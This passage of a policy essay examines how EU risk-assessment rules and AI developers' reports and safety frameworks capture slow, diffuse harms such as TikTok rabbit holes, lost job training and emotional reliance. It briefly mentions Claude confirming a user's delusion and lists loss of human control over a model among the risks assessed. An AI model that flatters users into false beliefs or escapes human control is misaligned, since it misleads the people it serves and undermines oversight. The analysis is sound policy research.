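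The Temu decision went furthest. The European Commission fined the online marketplace €200 million for failing to identify, analyse and assess its systemic risks diligently, as RTP's *Comissão Europeia multa Temu em 200 milhões por riscos para a saúde* (2026) reported. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping and had not examined whether its own recommender system promoted illegal goods. In October the Commission accepted an action plan under which Temu will analyse the risks of its own service, use "reliable metrics" to test its remedies and check its recommender system, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Three weeks later the Commission issued further preliminary findings against Temu over illegal and unsafe products, as Euronews' *EU warns Temu over failing to stop sale of illegal and unsafe*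 (2026) reported.

The harm from illegal goods is close to what product safety inspectors have always dealt with, since an inspector can buy a toy and find that it is dangerous. Another large fine for this kind of harm came in July 2026, when AliExpress had to pay €550 million over unsafe and illegal products, according to Chávarri (2026), in *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress por la venta*. The cases about slower damage to well-being are still preliminary, and none of the cases in the table concerns civic discourse.

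Enforcement has occasionally changed a design. In April 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok for launching an app in France and Spain without first assessing the risks. The app gave users points for watching videos and inviting friends. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and in August promised never to bring them back in the EU. But this was a new feature, which is much easier to give up than the main feed. *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes commitments Meta made in November 2026, but these concern tools for reporting content and making complaints.

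### How TikTok rated its rabbit holes

TikTok's main feed is the best example of a diffuse harm in these cases. Like the feed in the National Board of Trade's example, it shows people more of whatever they watch. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* lists sadness, isolation and body image as themes that can damage mental health when repeated endlessly, especially among minors and vulnerable adults.

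In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) shows that TikTok accepted in its 2025 assessment that repeated viewing of "Concentrated Content" may harm well-being even if every video is permitted. But TikTok rated this risk together with others, such as dangerous challenges and comparing oneself with other people. It rated the group as medium-high in severity and "likely", and the risk remaining after safeguards as "Medium".

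The main safeguard is software that breaks up runs of similar videos. TikTok does not disclose how much repetition the software allows. To support the Medium rating, TikTok cites the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, the safeguard deals with videos that do not break the rules, so the number of removals cannot show whether the safeguard works. For example, a girl could watch forty permitted videos about dieting in one evening without changing that number.

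The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose videos, give more weight to preferences users state themselves, and make its controls easier to find. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). It had also promised to challenge the February findings on addictive design. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender system (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*).

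Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, welcomes the case but argues that lasting change needs clear, binding rules on design. With such rules, the Commission would not have to prove that each company's assessment was inadequate. But the rules would also apply to feeds that do little harm, and a company could comply fully while finding another way to keep people watching.

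### ChatGPT from January 2027

The European Commission brought ChatGPT under the same duties on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI must comply by January 2027, so there is no ChatGPT assessment to judge yet.

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine because 159.1 million people in the EU use its search function. It is unclear how far the resulting duties extend to conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function could count as a "related system", in which case OpenAI would have to assess its risks too. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messages.

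A great deal depends on the answer. ChatGPT could confirm a user's delusion, as Sharma and colleagues found Claude doing, without searching for anything. An assessment limited to search would cover important matters, such as whether ChatGPT's choice of sources takes readers away from news sites, but could leave out the person who talks to it every night. (The AI Act's separate rules on systemic risk apply to the underlying model.)

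### Method, self-assessment or enforcement?

The risk assessment procedure led TikTok to identify a harm that builds up from lawful videos, the kind critics expect risk assessment to miss. The method therefore does not explain the company's Medium rating. TikTok failed to present relevant evidence about the harm. To gather such evidence, the company could limit repetition more strictly for a random tenth of its users, count how often each group still gets a fifth video on the same theme, and survey both groups about their mood. The Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends using surveys and product experiment results in this way.

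Self-assessment is a better explanation. TikTok chose which risks to group together, which figures to cite and how much repetition to tolerate. Gasiola and colleagues say this freedom allows risk hacking, although nothing in the published report proves that TikTok used it deliberately. A company that earns money from the time people spend watching also has an incentive not to find that watching harms them.

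Weak enforcement allowed poor assessments to continue. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) notes that Meta identified the risk of scam advertisements, but that the risk remained largely unchanged over four annual reports. Meta had even created its own category for deceptive content, so it must have known about the problem. Companies do seem to respond to pressure. Temu promised better measurements after a fine, and most companies now compare their child protection with the Commission's guidelines. However, public concern about children was also growing, and may have influenced companies as much as the guidelines did.

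For well-being, the failure seems to come mainly from platforms assessing themselves and regulators enforcing the rules late. The evidence on civic discourse is inconclusive. A platform could measure how varied its users' political reading is, but people disagree about how much variety a democracy needs, and nobody has a good way to estimate how much one app contributes to a fall in public trust. The companies have not published the measurements that would show how much of this harm risk assessment can capture.

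Stricter enforcement also wouldn't address harm that builds up across platforms. If a teenager watches ten videos on each of three apps, each company could assess its own ten perfectly and still miss the combined effect of all thirty. The European Board for Digital Services could combine the companies' figures, but only if all three counted the same thing.

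## What AI developers assess and report

AI developers also hold figures that outsiders cannot collect, such as how much electricity they used to train a model and how many people they paid to label its data. When they release a model, they usually publish a report with test results and known limitations. These reports give some idea of whether developers look for the social harms they could already measure.

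*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, examined 186 release reports and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. The researchers checked these documents for seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They also interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that develop models.

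Each source received a score from 0 to 3 for each subject. A report that did not mention bias scored 0, and one that only said "we check for bias" scored 1. A test result with little explanation scored 2, and one with enough detail for a reader to understand it scored 3.

Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this gap arises because the researchers included release reports that contained no social evaluation, but found third-party work by searching for such evaluations. The scores also measure detail rather than quality, so a full description of a poor test could earn a 3. Even so, 0.77 is low, because a vague mention of every subject would have earned a 1.

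Only 8 per cent of developers' reports covered data and moderation labour, and outsiders hardly covered it either. The table shows average scores for models released in the third quarter of each year.

| Year | Models | Environment | Bias | Sensitive content | Data and moderation labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4 | 2.25 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 2023 | 12 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2024 | 22 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
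| 2025 | 11 | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0 |

Reuel and colleagues report that scores fell for both the environment and bias. The environmental decline is clearer, because the bias score recovered in the last quarter they studied.

The interviews suggest some reasons. Developers test for sensitive content because a chatbot that produces hate speech damages their reputation. One interviewee said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and that companies often run evaluations only if they help to sell the product or affect business figures, or "if regulation forces us". Another said companies kept quiet about the environment because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are, but the motives are consistent with the scores.

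### Lack of will or lack of methods

Reporting most likely declined because developers became less willing to report. Reuel and colleagues found declines between successive releases from the same developer, so new developers with lower standards do not fully explain the overall decline. A developer that has published its energy use knows how to measure it. Meta's reports averaged 2.75 for environmental costs, while Anthropic's and Mistral's averaged zero. Practical obstacles, such as cloud companies refusing to disclose where a data centre is, make emissions harder to calculate, but they presumably existed in 2022 as well.

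For privacy and for data and moderation labour, Reuel and colleagues mainly blame a lack of reliable methods. This explanation is only partly convincing for labour. A developer may have no good measure of its moderators' well-being, but it can record how many it employs, where they live and what they earn.

The study's main limitation for diffuse harms is that it excluded effects on society, including those on trust, inequality, employment and the concentration of authority. The researchers assessed what a developer can usually test before anyone uses a model. A developer could score 3 on all seven subjects and still know nothing about how its model affects the training of junior accountants. The study therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that many developers don't report even the harms that are easier to measure.

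### Four compulsory risks

The EU's AI Act sets risk levels for AI systems and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Under these rules, a risk is systemic if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market, for example through harm to public health, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

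The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. It is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but providers that don't sign must still comply with the Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, signatories must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
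- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Signatories must also list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. They must draw on examples that include public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power. Each signatory then decides which of the listed risks are systemic for its model. If it decides that none are, it has to analyse only the four compulsory risks.

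Under the Code, a risk is more likely to count as systemic if it grows with the number of users, sets off other risks or is difficult to reverse, all of which could apply to slow social harms such as lost skills. It is also more likely to count if it can materialise rapidly or if a few actors can cause it, which fits sudden attacks better than slow harms.

The bigger obstacle is probably that a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Older, weaker chatbots can also flatter their users or make their essays more alike, so a provider could argue that these harms are not systemic in the legal sense, however many people they affect. The Code also defines harmful manipulation as "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs, which does not obviously include flattery from an assistant that agrees with people too readily.

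### How the list changed between drafts

Independent experts wrote the Code in several drafts, with comments from hundreds of participants. Reuel was a vice-chair of one of the working groups. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Code's requirements should be proportionate, and stricter for higher risks or "uncertain risks of severe harm".

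Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional* points out that the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice, in March 2025, moved discrimination from the compulsory list of risks to the optional one. Risks to privacy, the environment and democratic processes were also optional. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, objected that the AI Act explicitly includes fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk. Its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) blames the change on a narrow interpretation of the Act. Campaigners complained in an open letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), that the draft had also made it voluntary to assess the risks of child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

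Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, made nearly the opposite complaint in its *EU AI Act* comments on the same draft, arguing that the requirements on compulsory risks would shut out smaller developers and researchers. It also wanted companies to be able to focus on more immediate concerns instead of predicting technology years ahead.

The final Code kept the four compulsory risks, but signatories must now also consider the wider list when they identify risks. This improves the procedure critics had objected to, but signatories still decide what belongs on their own list, so there is no guarantee that anyone will analyse discrimination. The chairs and vice-chairs said they had faced "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. One advantage of a short list is that an authority can check more easily whether a provider has tested for four named dangers than whether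 it has considered the effects on society carefully enough.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

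The Commission described the duties more broadly than the Code's compulsory list does. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission included threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. The AI Office could therefore ask a provider why it had left discrimination off its own list of risks.

The EU's AI Office may not have enough staff to follow up on providers' answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The chairs and vice-chairs of the general-purpose AI Code of Practice had wanted 100 in the AI safety unit. Outsiders can't do much of this work, because the full risk reports go to the AI Office and the Code requires providers to publish summaries only in limited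 cases.

### Thirteen kinds of systemic risk

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024), written while the experts were drafting the Code, contains a much wider list. It draws on 86 documents, selected from 1,781 screened, and lists 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of those risks. The table matches these categories approximately to the final Code.

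| Treatment in the Code | Categories in the taxonomy |
|---|---|
| Compulsory, at least in part | Control, security, warfare, democracy, information |
| Mentioned as examples, but the provider decides | Discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, harms to non-humans, power |
| No close equivalent among the examples | Failures of governance, irreversible social change |

The first row includes democracy and information only because of manipulation. The provider would decide whether to assess a gradual, unintended loss of public trust.

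Uuk and colleagues conclude that systemic risks rarely have a single source and "tend to be cumulative rather than sudden events". If that is right, the Code's compulsory risks are not typical of the risks researchers discuss. But the taxonomy lists risks that academics have written about, without assessing how plausible each one is. Its length is a good reason to look at more than four risks, but it does not show that all 13 deserve equal effort.

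### Companies' own safety frameworks

Twelve AI companies have published the *frontier safety frameworks* they promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. These are policies for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent (Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

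These scores measure written commitments, so a company with good but unpublished procedures would score badly. The assessors also had to use their own judgement, and their organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42, which came third of the 12 companies, write its framework. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that they assessed.

The findings on scope depend less on the scoring. Nine of the 12 companies monitor only two to four kinds of risk, usually cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation or loss of control. None commits to a process for discovering new kinds of risk, and none expresses the risk it will tolerate as a combination of probability and severity.

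According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI and Meta say that the risks they choose should be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". A slow harm can therefore qualify only if people could not reverse it, even with effort.

Suppose AI tools cost 100 million workers $2,000 each in lost wages over ten years, for a total of $200 billion. OpenAI's framework treats hundreds of billions of dollars of damage as severe, so this harm would probably count as severe. But it would not be instantaneous, and OpenAI could argue that governments can compensate the workers. The framework would then exclude the harm, even if no government ever paid.

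### A score that falls when harm is slow

One of the 12 frameworks contains a scoring rule that makes the treatment of slow harm explicit. It belongs to the chip company NVIDIA, which sets out the details in Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The frequency term ranges from 1 to 4 and each of the other terms from 0.5 to 2, so the total runs from 1 to 64. The middle bracket represents severity. A permanent hazard scores 2 for duration and a transient one 0.5. For speed of onset, an instantaneous hazard scores 2, a rapid one 1, and a "gradual / cumulative" one 0.5.

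If a model gradually and permanently destroys a trade's ability to train people, the hazard's severity is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. A chatbot that suddenly stops working for a minute also has a severity of 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. If the two hazards are equally frequent and equally easy to detect and predict, they receive the same score. The rule has no term for how many people a hazard affects or how badly.

Speed also affects the score considerably. If the loss of training is highly probable (4), hidden (2) and uniform (1), the score is 4 × 2.5 × 3 = 30. The same loss would score 48 if it happened overnight.

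Giving slow hazards a lower score can be reasonable when people can notice them early and respond, as with a leaking pipe that somebody inspects every week. The extra time is much less useful when nobody notices the harm. NVIDIA's rule partly allows for this by giving hidden hazards a higher score for detectability, but it still lowers their score if they develop slowly. It would make more sense to reduce the score for slow onset only when the hazard is easy to detect.

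Simkin and colleagues say that the exact score matters less than how risks compare. But the onset term distorts that comparison by moving slow harms down the list. The initial screening has a similar effect. A recommendation engine for entertainment starts in the lowest of five categories, where engineers only have to document their test results, even though this kind of software runs the video feeds that the Commission has been investigating.

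NVIDIA's framework is broader than most. It lists large-scale discrimination as a possible hazard of frontier models, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that it emphasises risks in particular fields rather than only catastrophes. NVIDIA also said in 2025 that it was not developing frontier models. Because NVIDIA published the rule, outsiders can find the problem, which they couldn't do if the framework promised only to treat risks "as appropriate".

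### The defence that methods are immature

Developers can reply that nobody has worked out how to do this properly yet. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lends this some support. Most standards for managing AI risk date from before general-purpose models, and the technology changes too quickly for a stable scientific consensus to form. The paper sorts the remaining problems into three kinds: those where scientists disagree, those where new practices conflict with established risk management, and those where people know what to do but don't do it well.

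Ziosi and colleagues are fairly optimistic. They think substantial progress has made many problems visible, and warn that a subject with few listed problems may be one that researchers understand poorly. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that members are working on standard tests and on ways to check whether safeguards work. It adds that deciding which risks are acceptable requires public discussion.

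This is a reasonable defence of poor estimates of AI's effect on democracy, but it does not excuse the missing energy figures, which belong to the third kind of problem. Progress may also be uneven. Ziosi and colleagues approach the subject from a safety perspective and give priority to the ISO/IEC guide, which defines harm only in terms of health, property and the environment. Better methods for preventing a biological attack may not help measure a slow change in who gets hired.

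### Studying effects after release

The Code requires signatories to monitor their models after release. It suggests methods such as collecting feedback from users, talking to the people affected and supporting independent research. But this monitoring is meant to check the systemic risks that the signatory has identified, so harms missing from the signatory's list may go unstudied.

Some developers already study wider effects voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, studied disempowerment in conversations with Claude, but the study covered only one week in detail. The company's Economic Index, which began in February 2025, makes repeated measurements. It matches anonymised conversations to occupational tasks and records whether people work on a task with Claude or hand it over. Between the first measurements and August 2025, the share of conversations in which users handed over a whole task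 rose from 27 to 39 per cent.

An index like this could detect accountants delegating more junior work to AI each year, but it can't show what happens to the trainees firms no longer hire. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues partly solved this problem by combining Anthropic's data with payroll records. They found that employment of young people fell mainly in occupations where people used AI to automate work rather than to assist with it. The index also leaves out other companies' models, and comparable data from several developers would help with this.

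OpenAI has looked for a different kind of diffuse harm, heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users, or around 1.2 million of about 800 million people, showed signs of it. It also said it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models. If OpenAI repeated the estimate after each update, it could detect a model that encourages more attachment, especially if it gave the new version to a random group of users first. The estimate alone can't show whether ChatGPT makes people lonelier.

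Both companies decide what to count and whether to publish it. Environmental reporting declined when companies had the same freedom, so they could also stop publishing these figures if the results became embarrassing. The AI Office could make that less likely by treating harms such as emotional dependence as possible systemic risks and asking every provider for the same measurements each year.
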